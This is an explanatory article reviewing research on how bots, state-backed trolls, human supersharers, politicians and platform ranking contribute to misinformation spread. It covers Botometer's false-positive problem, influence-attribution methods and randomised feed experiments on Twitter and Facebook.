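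In its builders' tests, Botometer had an AUC of 94%, meaning it gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human 94% of the time. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare bots are, but the chance that a flagged account is a bot does.

Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a detector flags 90% of bots (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of humans (its specificity). Among 10,000 accounts, the results would be as follows.

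| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Humans | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts, or about 49%, are bots. A researcher who counted flags would also report that 9.25% of accounts are bots, nearly double the true figure. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 5%.

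The same correction shows that the 6% figure is an unreliable estimate of the share of bots. If 6% of accounts were flagged at these error rates, only about 1.2% would be bots, and more than four-fifths of the flagged accounts would belong to people. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 5%, the share of bots would be about 5.6%. Nobody knows which rate applied to the accounts in the sample.

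Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tried to measure Botometer's errors. They chose accounts that were mostly easy to classify, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly labelled bots, and accounts that Botometer's builders had labelled. They collected the scores of 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019 and weighted the results as if 15% of all accounts were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Over the three months, 27% of the labelled bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected for their main test set crossed the cut-off at least once.

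Botometer's builders replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts went to Twitter automatically. The builders also released a fourth version of the tool. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it is better but expect it to remain weak in other languages and to keep giving unstable scores. The builders had themselves advised against using any single cut-off score to separate bots from humans. *Social Bots* (2023), a review that uses Botometer as its case study, argues that detection is needed because bots remain common and keep changing their tactics.

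Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) make a harsher criticism in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. They conclude that researchers who relied on Botometer were actually studying its false positives.

A detector that was right half the time could not plausibly produce that result. Definitions may explain part of it, because Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that malicious operators run to manipulate opinion. They would not count an account that automatically posts headlines, although it is a bot in the sense used here. A person inspecting accounts can also miss a bot that imitates people well. Even so, if the accounts they inspected are typical, there are far fewer deceptive bots in the data this literature studies than the published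 figures suggest.

Vosoughi and colleagues' main result, that false news has an advantage among humans, held up under every detector setting they tried. Their result about bots is more vulnerable to detector errors. If a detector flagged accounts more or less at random, removing the flagged accounts would slow true and false news about equally, which is what they found. In Shao and colleagues' study, the detector may have mistaken very busy people for bots. They tested whether Botometer gives busier accounts higher scores and report that it does not. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the 55 or so accounts were automated. It is safer to conclude only that a small group of accounts, some of them probably bots, posted about a third of the tweets.

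### Why a share of the posts is not an effect

Even a perfect bot detector would show only which tweets bots posted, not how much of the spread they caused. Suppose an article gets 100 tweets, 31 of them from bots. If the 69 humans all found the article for themselves, deleting the bots would remove 31 tweets, which perhaps hardly anybody saw. If 40 of the humans were retweeting a bot and would not otherwise have come across the article, deleting the bots would remove 71 tweets.

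Shao and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that bots lead humans to share articles. Accounts that were likely bots were more common in the first few seconds after an article appeared than later. People retweeted these accounts almost as often as they retweeted other people. The more bots tweeted an article, the more humans did, and human tweets rose more than proportionally.

These patterns fit the idea that bots cause humans to share, but each has another possible explanation. Software reacts faster than people, so bots would arrive first even if they made no difference. The analysis of early activity covered only the 1,000 most viral articles, and articles that didn't spread may also have had bots in their first seconds. A striking headline could attract both bots and people, which would make their numbers rise together. Human retweets of bots are the strongest evidence of the three,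 because they record a person passing on a particular bot's post, but that person might have come across the same link elsewhere an hour later.

In the same study, Shao and colleagues also simulated deleting accounts from a network of 227,363 that had retweeted links to low-credibility articles, or had posted links that others retweeted, before the 2016 US election. They disconnected accounts one at a time in different orders and counted what was left. Starting with the most influential accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, did the most damage to the network. Starting with the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of articles in circulation.

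This resembles a removal effect, except that people in the simulation don't change their behavior when bots are deleted. Someone who had retweeted a deleted bot does not retweet another account instead, which overstates the bots' importance. The simulation also understates their importance, because Twitter's data attach every retweet to the original poster and so don't show who saw a link because a bot had retweeted it. Deleting a bot that only retweeted other accounts therefore removes its own retweets but none of the retweets they led to. The data don't show which error is larger.

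### Estimating what particular accounts added

Researchers can avoid relying on bot detectors by studying accounts that a platform has identified as part of a campaign. Before 2021, Twitter published lists of accounts it had linked to governments. Many of these were trolls run by people, so estimates based on the lists describe organised campaigns more than automation.

Salamanos and Iordanou (2020), in *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, used 152.5 million tweets from the seven weeks before the 2016 election. The data included 822 accounts that Twitter had listed as linked to Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Bangladesh. They reconstructed about 46,000 cascades with at least 100 retweeters each, and used earlier interactions to infer which accounts each retweeter probably followed. A retweeter might have got the post from its original author or from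 any account they followed that had already shared it.

They then divided the credit with a version of the Shapley value. If three accounts could have informed a user, each gets a quarter of the credit for that user. The share isn't a third because the user also counts as a player, so any of four players might come first.

The state-backed accounts had an average Shapley value 83 times that of regular users, but only 233 of them took part in the reconstructed cascades, alongside 3.6 million regular users. Multiplying each group's average by its size gives the state-backed accounts about 0.5% of all the credit. By this measure, 206 of the 233 had no influence, and the highest-placed, TEN_GOP, ranked 27th among all accounts. The leading accounts overall included those of Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, WikiLeaks, Fox News and CNN.

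These figures probably understate covert activity. The data covered 41% of the listed accounts active at the time, although those accounts had produced 78% of the listed accounts' tweets. "Regular" accounts were simply those that Twitter had not listed. By the time of the study, Twitter had suspended 23 of the 100 most influential regular accounts, for reasons that Salamanos and Iordanou could not see. More importantly, the method gives credit to every account that could have informed a user. Its Shapley values divide that credit according to the routes a post could have taken, so a user who would have retweeted the post anyway counts as much as one whom a troll persuaded.

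Estimating the effect on later behaviour was the aim of Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*. They studied tweets spreading unsubstantiated financial allegations about Emmanuel Macron before the French presidential election of 2017. For each account, they wanted to know how many more tweets the allegations would attract if that account took part than if it stayed out. The impact of account j is

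ζ_j = (1/N) × Σ_i [Y_i(j takes part) − Y_i(j stays out)],

where N is the number of accounts in the network and Y_i is the number of tweets that account i posts about the allegations. If four accounts would post ten tweets between them with j taking part and four without it, j's impact is 6/4, or 1.5.

Only one of those two worlds happens, so Smith and colleagues estimated the other with a statistical model. In it, the number of tweets an account posts depends on whether the account is itself a source of the story, how much of the story reaches it through its contacts, its popularity, and its community. Exposure through a contact's contact counts for less than exposure through a direct contact. The model includes popularity and community to separate influence from resemblance, because people with similar views would tend to post similar things without prompting.

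The estimates showed the influence of accounts that simple counts would miss. Pamela_Moore13, an account run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, posted only 10 tweets on the subject and had 31 retweets, but its estimated impact was 1.65 extra tweets per account in the network. An anonymised account with 12 tweets and 15 retweets scored 0.41. TEN_GOP, which ranked 27th in the American data, scored 1.38, close to the 1.55 of the Russian broadcaster RT America.

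Of the methods so far, this one comes nearest to a counterfactual. Its weak point is assuming that popularity and community capture everything that makes connected people post about the same story. If members of one community were all reacting to the same television report, the model could attribute the others' tweets to whoever tweeted first. The model also leaves out Twitter's ranking system, so if the feed showed an account's tweets to many strangers, the model would count the result as that account's influence.

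Smith and colleagues also tested Botometer on the French-language network, where it was no better than chance at picking out accounts in the communities that pushed the allegations. They add that Botometer is meant to find automation in general, whereas people run many campaign accounts. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Botometer's accuracy than against the many studies that have used a bot score as a sign of a covert campaign.

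González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, also found that verified accounts were significantly more visible than unverified bots, though bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts. In *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, González-Bailón cautions that the study did not test whether bots can hijack hashtags or manipulate a platform's ranking. Fake engagement of that kind would leave little trace in a network of retweets.

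### Who saw the posts, and whether they had an effect

The studies above measure sharing, whereas *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measures potential exposure. It combines survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users, collected at several points in the 2016 campaign, with the posts available in the same users' timelines. The exposure is only potential because some of those posts may never have appeared on a user's screen.

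Eady and colleagues estimate from the sample that 32 million Americans had at least one post from a Russian account in their timelines during the eight months before the election. The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four such posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

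Respondents saw most of these posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. By election day, such retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures. A count by type of account would therefore credit most of the exposure to human sharers, although Russian operators wrote the posts and both groups were necessary for the posts to reach respondents. Without the Russian accounts, the same users might still have retweeted similar material from somebody else.

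Eady and colleagues then compared changes in each person's views with the amount of Russian material in that person's timeline. They found no meaningful link between this exposure and policy opinions, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. For 17 of the 18 outcomes on opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For voting, they estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

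This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on the people who were exposed, but weaker evidence about how the posts might affect others. Strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents, so the people who saw the most had the least room to move towards Trump. Exposure was not random, and Eady and colleagues stress that they cannot call their estimates causal. They studied only Twitter, not the hacking of politicians' emails or the political row after the campaign was discovered.

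Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment on Reddit, reported in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they gave awards to inexperienced users for posts or comments on uncontroversial subjects. Some awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary person, and others from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The accompanying message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral sense, or explained that the award was a lottery prize. Including a control group that got no award, there were nine groups of around 270 users each. Because users were assigned to groups at random, the control group shows directly what the recipients would have done without the award.

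Recipients did not post more afterwards than the control group, whichever account had rewarded them, though they were more likely to thank the apparent human than the bot. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce activity over the next 12 hours, with a p-value of 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their total length. But Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple tests and then reported uncorrected p-values. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, so the reduction may be due to chance.

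The experiment tested one step in how bots might help spread rumours, whether attention from an automated account makes people more active, and in this case it did not. The experiment involved no false content, and the bot announced that it was a bot, whereas one in an influence campaign would hide this. The bot also rewarded people only once, while an operator could give the same user many likes from different accounts.

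### What language models have changed

Most of the evidence so far describes bots that repeated links, retweeted one another or posted fixed text. Language models remove some of the signs that gave these bots away. One operator can now use AI agents to run hundreds of accounts, each with its own name and opinions, that answer anyone who replies and need never post the same sentence twice.

This weakens detectors that score accounts one at a time, because their training examples come from an older kind of bot. In the earlier example, if the detector caught 45% of bots instead of 90% and still wrongly flagged 5% of humans, it would flag 225 bots and 475 people, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be bots. Newer methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Agents that paraphrase one another would defeat a search for identical text, so detection would have to rely on signals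 such as shared links, timing and login details. Only the platform can see login details.

Outside researchers have also lost much of their access to data. Shao and colleagues, Salamanos and Iordanou, and Smith and colleagues all collected tweets through Twitter's public data interface, and Botometer used it to score accounts. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Botometer could no longer score new accounts. Repeating the 2018 work on X in 2026 would require the company's cooperation or a large budget. The most detailed estimates of what bots and trolls contributed are therefore about Twitter in 2016 and 2017, before automated accounts could hold a conversation. Oda and colleagues still had enough access to Reddit to run their experiment, which is one reason evidence from 2025 and 2026 may come increasingly from platforms other than X.

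AI companies can see some activity that outside observers of the platforms cannot, because influence operators use their products. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents presented as leaks. It said some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials. It also said the Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

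Outlets carried the Iranian articles, but the comments had no such distribution and apparently drew no audience. This fits the older finding that verified accounts are more visible than bots, though a single campaign is weak evidence. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it caught, and its records would not include an operator running an open-weight model on private computers. The ignored comments may have been the clumsiest, and a comment that passed for a real person's would be harder to find and count.

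Counting accounts could also miss much of what the operators did. If only people had shared the Iranian articles, the count would attribute none of the spread to bots, even though the articles carried the names of journalists who did not exist.

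## How much is due to human sharers, and to which of them?

Shao and colleagues estimate that likely bots posted about a third of the tweets linking to low-credibility articles in 2016 and 2017, and other accounts posted the rest. Less than 1% of accounts do most of the sharing, mainly by reposting what other people wrote, while ordinary users rarely share such links. How much is due to human sharers therefore depends on whether we attribute a retweet to the person who retweeted it, the person who wrote the post or the platform that encouraged them both.

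### A very small group of sharers

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched US voter records to Twitter accounts in order to study real people. The panel had 16,442 accounts active between August and December 2016. The researchers counted links to sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial checks. About 16 accounts, 0.1% of the panel, made 79.8% of those shares. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the median panel member.

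Sixteen accounts are too few to describe as a group. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, used a panel of 664,391 voters during the 2020 election. They linked an account to a voter only if nobody else in the same city or state had that full name, in either the voter records or the Twitter data. They defined supersharers as the people who made 80% of the panel's fake-news shares, and found only 2,107 of them, or 0.3% of the panel. For other political news, 11,199 people made 80% of the shares.

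Supersharers were 58 years old on average, compared with 41 for the panel, and 59% were women. In the main paper, 64% are Republicans. In a supplementary table, 38% are registered Republicans, perhaps because the table includes people with no recorded party, but that is still higher than the 14% for the whole panel.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available from followed accounts, and for 11.3% of followers they were the only source. A group that makes 80% of the shares can supply only about a quarter of the exposure, even among its own followers, because they also follow outlets, politicians and accounts outside the panel. Like Eady and colleagues, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could measure only potential exposure.

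The 5.2% is probably too low for supersharers as a whole. The panel was drawn from a larger collection of accounts that covers about 3% of adult American Twitter users. If supersharers were equally common among the rest, there were about 70,000 in total, and many more voters followed at least one.

To estimate what suspending supersharers would achieve, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified 1,639 of them from their August tweets and counted what the same accounts posted from September to November. These accounts posted 66.8% of the panel's fake-news shares in that period. The full effect of removal would also include any later sharing that those posts prompted. The estimate assumes that suspended users would not return under other names and that nobody else would post more fake news in their place. A limit of 50 retweets a day would have removed 42.4% of supersharers' fake news, but also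 45.6% of their other content. Twitter had suspended 23% of supersharers by December 2021, mostly in January of that year, two months after the election.

More recent data show that sharing is similarly concentrated on Bluesky. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) reports that only 0.13% of users had shared any link to a low-credibility source, and that ten accounts posted 62% of these links. Because so few accounts posted most of the links, a single automated news feed could change the 62% figure considerably.

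### Did software do the sharing?

Grinberg and colleagues thought many of their supersharers were cyborgs, because the accounts posted so much and some of their tweets appeared to come from apps. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tested this idea in three ways.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues took a random sample from each group of accounts that Botometer, the bot detector, had scored at 0.7 or higher. They judged whether each account's tweets looked automated, without knowing which group it came from. If the scores were reliable probabilities, at least 70% of these accounts should have been bots. Only 7.1% of the supersharers' accounts looked automated (confidence interval 2% to 12.2%). Because the sample contained only high-scoring accounts, the researchers treat 7.1% as an upper limit for supersharers in general.

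They then compared posting times, since software often posts at unusual hours or regular intervals. Supersharers posted at about the same times of day as other users, with slightly shorter gaps between posts and longer sessions. Finally, they checked which apps had sent the tweets and found that about 3.5% of supersharers used apps that can post automatically, compared with nearly 9% of the heaviest sharers of other political news.

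Supersharers stood out for their retweeting, which made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's tweets and 32.7% of the average panel member's. Swire-Thompson says in Horizons' *Fake-news supersharers* that they are "literally sitting at their computer pressing retweet". Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cannot rule out more sophisticated automation, though manual retweeting is the simpler explanation.

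This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' estimate that bots posted 31% of low-credibility tweets. Every account in the panel had to carry the name and location of a registered voter, so few bots could have entered it. The 80% is a share of what these voters posted, whereas the 31% is a share of all public tweets linking to the sites on Shao and colleagues' list, so neither figure can be subtracted from the other.

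### How false posts spread on Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, on *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), so they had view counts and the route each reshared post took. Studies of Twitter had to infer those routes. They studied about a billion Facebook posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For privacy reasons, they could examine individual cascades only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of those posts false.

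Facebook posts could start with Pages, Groups or individual users. Pages, which celebrities, politicians and brands use, could have unlimited followers and averaged about 18,000. Groups averaged about 4,200 members. Users could have at most 5,000 friends and averaged 495.

Pages started more than half of the large cascades, but users started 89% of the false ones. False posts passed from friend to friend through long, narrow chains and grew more slowly than other posts, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter. Resharing was concentrated here too, with about 1% of users accounting for most reshares of misinformation. That estimate comes from a separate panel of recruited participants, because the cascade data did not identify users.

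Users started most of the false cascades, but false posts from Pages tended to attract more views. Among false posts with at least 100 reshares, 10.6% of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those from users.

The user-to-user pattern may reflect Facebook's rules more than the nature of false news. A Page that received two "strikes" from fact-checkers within 90 days, or a Group that received three, lost visibility. Individual users faced no such penalty until 2021, so the rules left friend-to-friend sharing open. González-Bailón and colleagues think this is the simplest explanation, though they cannot establish it with their data. If they are right, Facebook's policy increased the share of misinformation counted as spread by ordinary users.

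Changes over time also suggest that moderation mattered. Daily views of large false cascades fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election, although interest in politics was presumably rising. Facebook was introducing emergency measures against viral misinformation at the time. Views jumped the day after the election, and the number of large false cascades rose about tenfold in December as Facebook withdrew some of the measures. But there was no control group, and Meta did not give the academic researchers the details they requested about the measures.

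In 2020 Facebook's main feed showed only advertisements and posts from friends, Groups and accounts that a user followed, so posts had to travel through those connections. Facebook now also recommends posts from strangers, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. Friend-to-friend sharing probably matters less on Facebook now than it did in 2020.

### Why people share: inattention, partisanship or habit

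Researchers disagree about why people share false news. One explanation is that people could recognise much of it as false but do not stop to consider whether it is true. In an experiment reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, participants were much worse at telling true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes a way to test this explanation. A reminder about accuracy should affect people who have forgotten to consider it, but not trolls who share falsehoods knowingly. In the COVID-19 research, asking people to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline nearly tripled the gap between their sharing of true and false headlines. Other researchers later tested this and found a smaller, 1.4-fold improvement.

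Another explanation is partisanship, where people share what helps their own side. Grinberg and colleagues found that Twitter users mostly shared political links from sources that matched their politics. Once exposed to such a link, liberals and conservatives shared it at similar rates, whether the source was fake or genuine. Yet 21% of the people on the extreme right who shared political content had shared fake news, compared with fewer than 5% on the left and in the centre. Much of that gap may therefore come from what reached people's feeds, which depends on whom they follow. But this analysis excluded the most prolific accounts, which had made most of the fake-news shares.

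Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, propose habit as a third explanation. They argue that likes and comments reward people for sharing posts that attract attention, and that after enough repetition, seeing the share button prompts them to share with little thought. They ran four online studies with 2,476 participants, who decided whether to share each of 16 headlines by pressing a simulated Facebook button. In the first study, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits made 37% of the shares of false headlines. In another, habitual sharers were more willing than others to share headlines that conflicted with their politics, which partisanship alone would not predict.

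These studies measured habit by asking people how automatically they shared news, so they cannot show that habit caused the sharing. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 re-examination, also found that three of the studies recruited participants through an online marketplace without checking whether they were paying attention. People who clicked at random would score near the middle of the habit scale, above most participants, and would share true and false headlines equally often, so they would look like habitual sharers who did not care about truth.

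Transparent Replications also rejected the claim that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharers. The second study found no evidence that an accuracy reminder affected them differently from other people, so the reminder may have helped everyone equally. Ceylan and colleagues reply that they have repeated the findings many times, including with attention checks. Transparent Replications did not rerun the study, so its criticism weakens the evidence for the habit explanation but does not show that the explanation is false.

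The fourth study is the most useful because it randomly assigned rewards. During training on 80 headlines, one group earned points for sharing true headlines and withholding false ones, another earned points for doing the reverse, and a control group earned nothing. Everyone then saw 16 new headlines without rewards and chose which to share as they normally would.

| Training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
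|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 54% | 33% |
| No points | 40% | 24% |

The rewards continued to affect sharing after they stopped. The groups did not differ in how important they considered accuracy, so the training seems to have changed people's behavior but not their goals. But people rewarded for accuracy shared 24% of false headlines, the same as the control group. They improved only by sharing more true headlines.

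If rewards shape sharing, the platform is one of the causes of human resharing, because it chose which posts earn likes and how visible those likes are. The worked example credited 49% of the added exposures to human resharing. An analyst who treated the reward design as a separate contributor would move some of that credit to the platform. The fourth study supports this change only in principle, because it covered one session with points instead of years of likes and did not measure how much Facebook's own rewards had trained its users.

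None of these explanations has been properly tested on supersharers. If supersharers were as common among Ceylan and colleagues' participants as in the voter panel, the four studies together would have included about eight. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say they do not know whether supersharers are acting as political activists, trying to mislead people or spreading misinformation unintentionally.

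### Politicians, celebrities and news outlets

Supersharers mostly retweet, so others wrote most of what they spread. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) distinguishes "amplifiers", who mostly reshare, from "super-spreaders", who create content. It finds that a few creators dominate the top ranks of misinformation spreaders. According to Scimex's *Twitter may have been overlooking misinformation superspreaders*, a study of more than two million tweets from 2020 found that the leading spreaders included pundits with large followings, low-credibility outlets and personal accounts connected to those outlets.

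The ranking of accounts depends on who gets credit for a retweet. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues credit the person who retweeted. *Unmasking Superspreaders* credits the original author, and recommends finding human superspreaders with a measure borrowed from academic publishing. An author scores 10 if 10 of their conspiracy tweets each had at least 10 retweets. A single viral post earns a low score, so a celebrity who repeats one false claim to millions could rank below an obscure account that posts such claims every day. The extra reach requires both the author and the retweeter, so the two methods can each give full credit for the same retweet to a different person.

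Prominent people can also reach a large audience without any retweets. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) scored 816 public figures and organisations by how often the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated their statements false. People who followed those with worse scores shared lower-quality news. The figures may have influenced them, or they may have chosen figures who suited their existing views. More than 122 million accounts followed at least one of these public figures and organisations (Mosleh and Rand, 2023), while the median supersharer had 1,148 followers.

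A few politicians appear to account for much of the low-credibility content that politicians share. In *When do parties lie*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) checked the links in 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. Radical-right parties were far more likely than other parties, including other conservative ones, to link to unreliable sources, according to PsyPost's *Political lies have a pattern*. Among US elected officials, Republicans shared such sources about twenty times as often as Democrats, according to VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation on social media*.

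Attention may encourage some politicians to share low-credibility information, much as likes may train other users to do so. PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* reports that Republican legislators who posted such information tended to get more likes, shares and comments, but that researchers did not find this pattern among Democrats. These are correlations, so the posts may have attracted attention for other reasons.

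In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of politicians by using a mobile app to alter the X timelines of randomly assigned participants. One group saw an unchanged timeline, another saw no posts by political elites, and a third saw no posts by or mentioning them. Blocking political leaders made participants less susceptible to misinformation and reduced their sharing of low-credibility content. Random assignment makes this better evidence of influence than a count of followers or retweets. However, the experiment measured only the effect on participants, so it does not show how far a rumour would spread if leaders' posts disappeared for everyone.

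Platform rules can hide politicians' part in spreading misinformation. Under Meta's policy in 2020, fact-checkers could not rate politicians' own statements on their Pages, and those Pages were exempt from the penalties for repeated misinformation. The 114,000 false posts in the Facebook study therefore omit such statements, so the 89% attributed to individual users is probably too high. Rand told MIT Sloan that policies giving elites "a free pass" can be problematic.

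Respected news outlets can mislead people too. Nearly 55 million people on Facebook viewed a Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story was factually accurate, but its headline implied, without evidence, that the vaccine had killed him. A study that identifies misinformation by the reliability of its source would leave out those views.

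## What happened when platforms' ranking was switched off or altered for real users?

Share counts don't measure the ranking system's contribution, so researchers have to measure it by changing the ranking for some users and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same. If users are assigned to feeds at random, the study is a randomised feed experiment.

Random assignment gives the two groups about the same mix of ages, political views and habits, so the difference between their averages estimates the feed's effect. If users with ranked feeds see an average of 6 low-credibility posts a day and users with chronological feeds see 9, ranking reduces exposure by an estimated 3 posts a day. Some participants switch back to their old feed. Researchers usually still count them in their assigned group, since people who switch back may differ from people who don't, and call the result the intention-to-treat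 effect.

The estimate applies to changing a few users' feeds while everyone else's stays the same. In the worked example with three causes, removing ranking moved every user to a chronological feed and cut a post's exposures from 100,000 to 40,000. But a participant in a real experiment still receives posts that friends with ranked feeds have reshared. The feed given to some users therefore affects what others see, which researchers call spillover.

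### Twitter's chronological holdout and the amplification ratio

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed. This group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared it with a sample of 4% of users who had ranked feeds. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

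They measured the difference with an amplification ratio. For any set of tweets, it is

(share of the ranked group that saw a tweet from the set ÷ share of the chronological group that saw one) − 1.

A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 30% of the ranked group and 20% of the chronological group saw a politician's tweets, the ratio is 50%. A ratio of zero means the tweets reached the same share of both groups, and a negative ratio means ranking reduced their reach.

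Huszár and colleagues calculated the ratio for tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In six of the countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing rival. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the UK, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

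A ratio of a implies that ranking accounted, on balance, for a/(1 + a) of the users reached in the ranked group. That share is 1.67/2.67, or about 63%, for Canada's Conservatives and about 30% for the Liberals. These are removal effects, so they cannot be added to the removal effects of bots or human sharers.

The gap between parties disappeared when Huszár and colleagues compared politicians one at a time. Individual amplification ratios ranged from below zero to as high as 400%, but party membership did not predict whose were high or low. Overlapping audiences can explain why a party's ratio differs from those of its politicians. Suppose two politicians in one party each reach the same 100 users in the chronological group, and ranking shows each of them to 50 more, so each has a ratio of 50%. If the extra users are different people, the party's audience grows from 100 to 200, a ratio of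 100%. If they are the same people, it grows to 150, a ratio of 50%.

Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that it favours extremes. The results for news were less clear. Under one organisation's media bias ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones. Under another organisation's ratings, it amplified left-wing outlets by only 10.5%, less than it amplified outlets in the other categories. Huszár and colleagues did not study misinformation, though they suggest the same method could be used to do so.

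Spillover probably makes these ratios too low. Users in the holdout group saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted, so ranking increased the reach of popular tweets in both groups. In the worked example, a post reaches 100,000 screens with ranking and 40,000 without, so comparing the platform with and without ranking would give a ratio of 150%. If friends' reshares made holdout users 70% as likely as other users to see the post, the experiment would give a ratio of 43%. Huszár and colleagues also note that Twitter had used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment was partly changing the system it measured.

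### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta and outside academics ran a larger set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds, and the researchers surveyed them up to five times and recorded what they saw. The changes to their feeds lasted from 24 September to 23 December. The academics had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication.

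Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of users. The project's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), reports that in the chronological feed the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6% of Facebook feeds, rose by 68.8%. On Instagram it rose by 22.1%, from a base of 1.3%. Untrustworthy sources were those with at least two "strikes" from Meta's fact-checkers.

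On Facebook in late 2020, ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, so in the terms of the worked example, its removal effect for this content was negative. Part of the reason is probably that Facebook penalizes repeat offenders by ranking their posts lower, which is impossible in a purely chronological feed. Ranking had the opposite effect on uncivil posts, which fell by 43% when Facebook users moved to the chronological feed. A platform can therefore be right that its ranking protects users from one kind of harmful content, even though the same ranking exposes them to more of another.

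The 68.8% increase is in the share of the feed made up of untrustworthy posts, but the chronological group also spent less time on the platform. Participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time there than the average monthly user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group. If the chronological group also saw a fifth fewer posts, the number of untrustworthy posts they saw rose by about a third rather than two-thirds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube, where the researchers did not control what people saw.

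The chronological feed had no significant effect on participants' polarisation over issues, their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) or their political knowledge.

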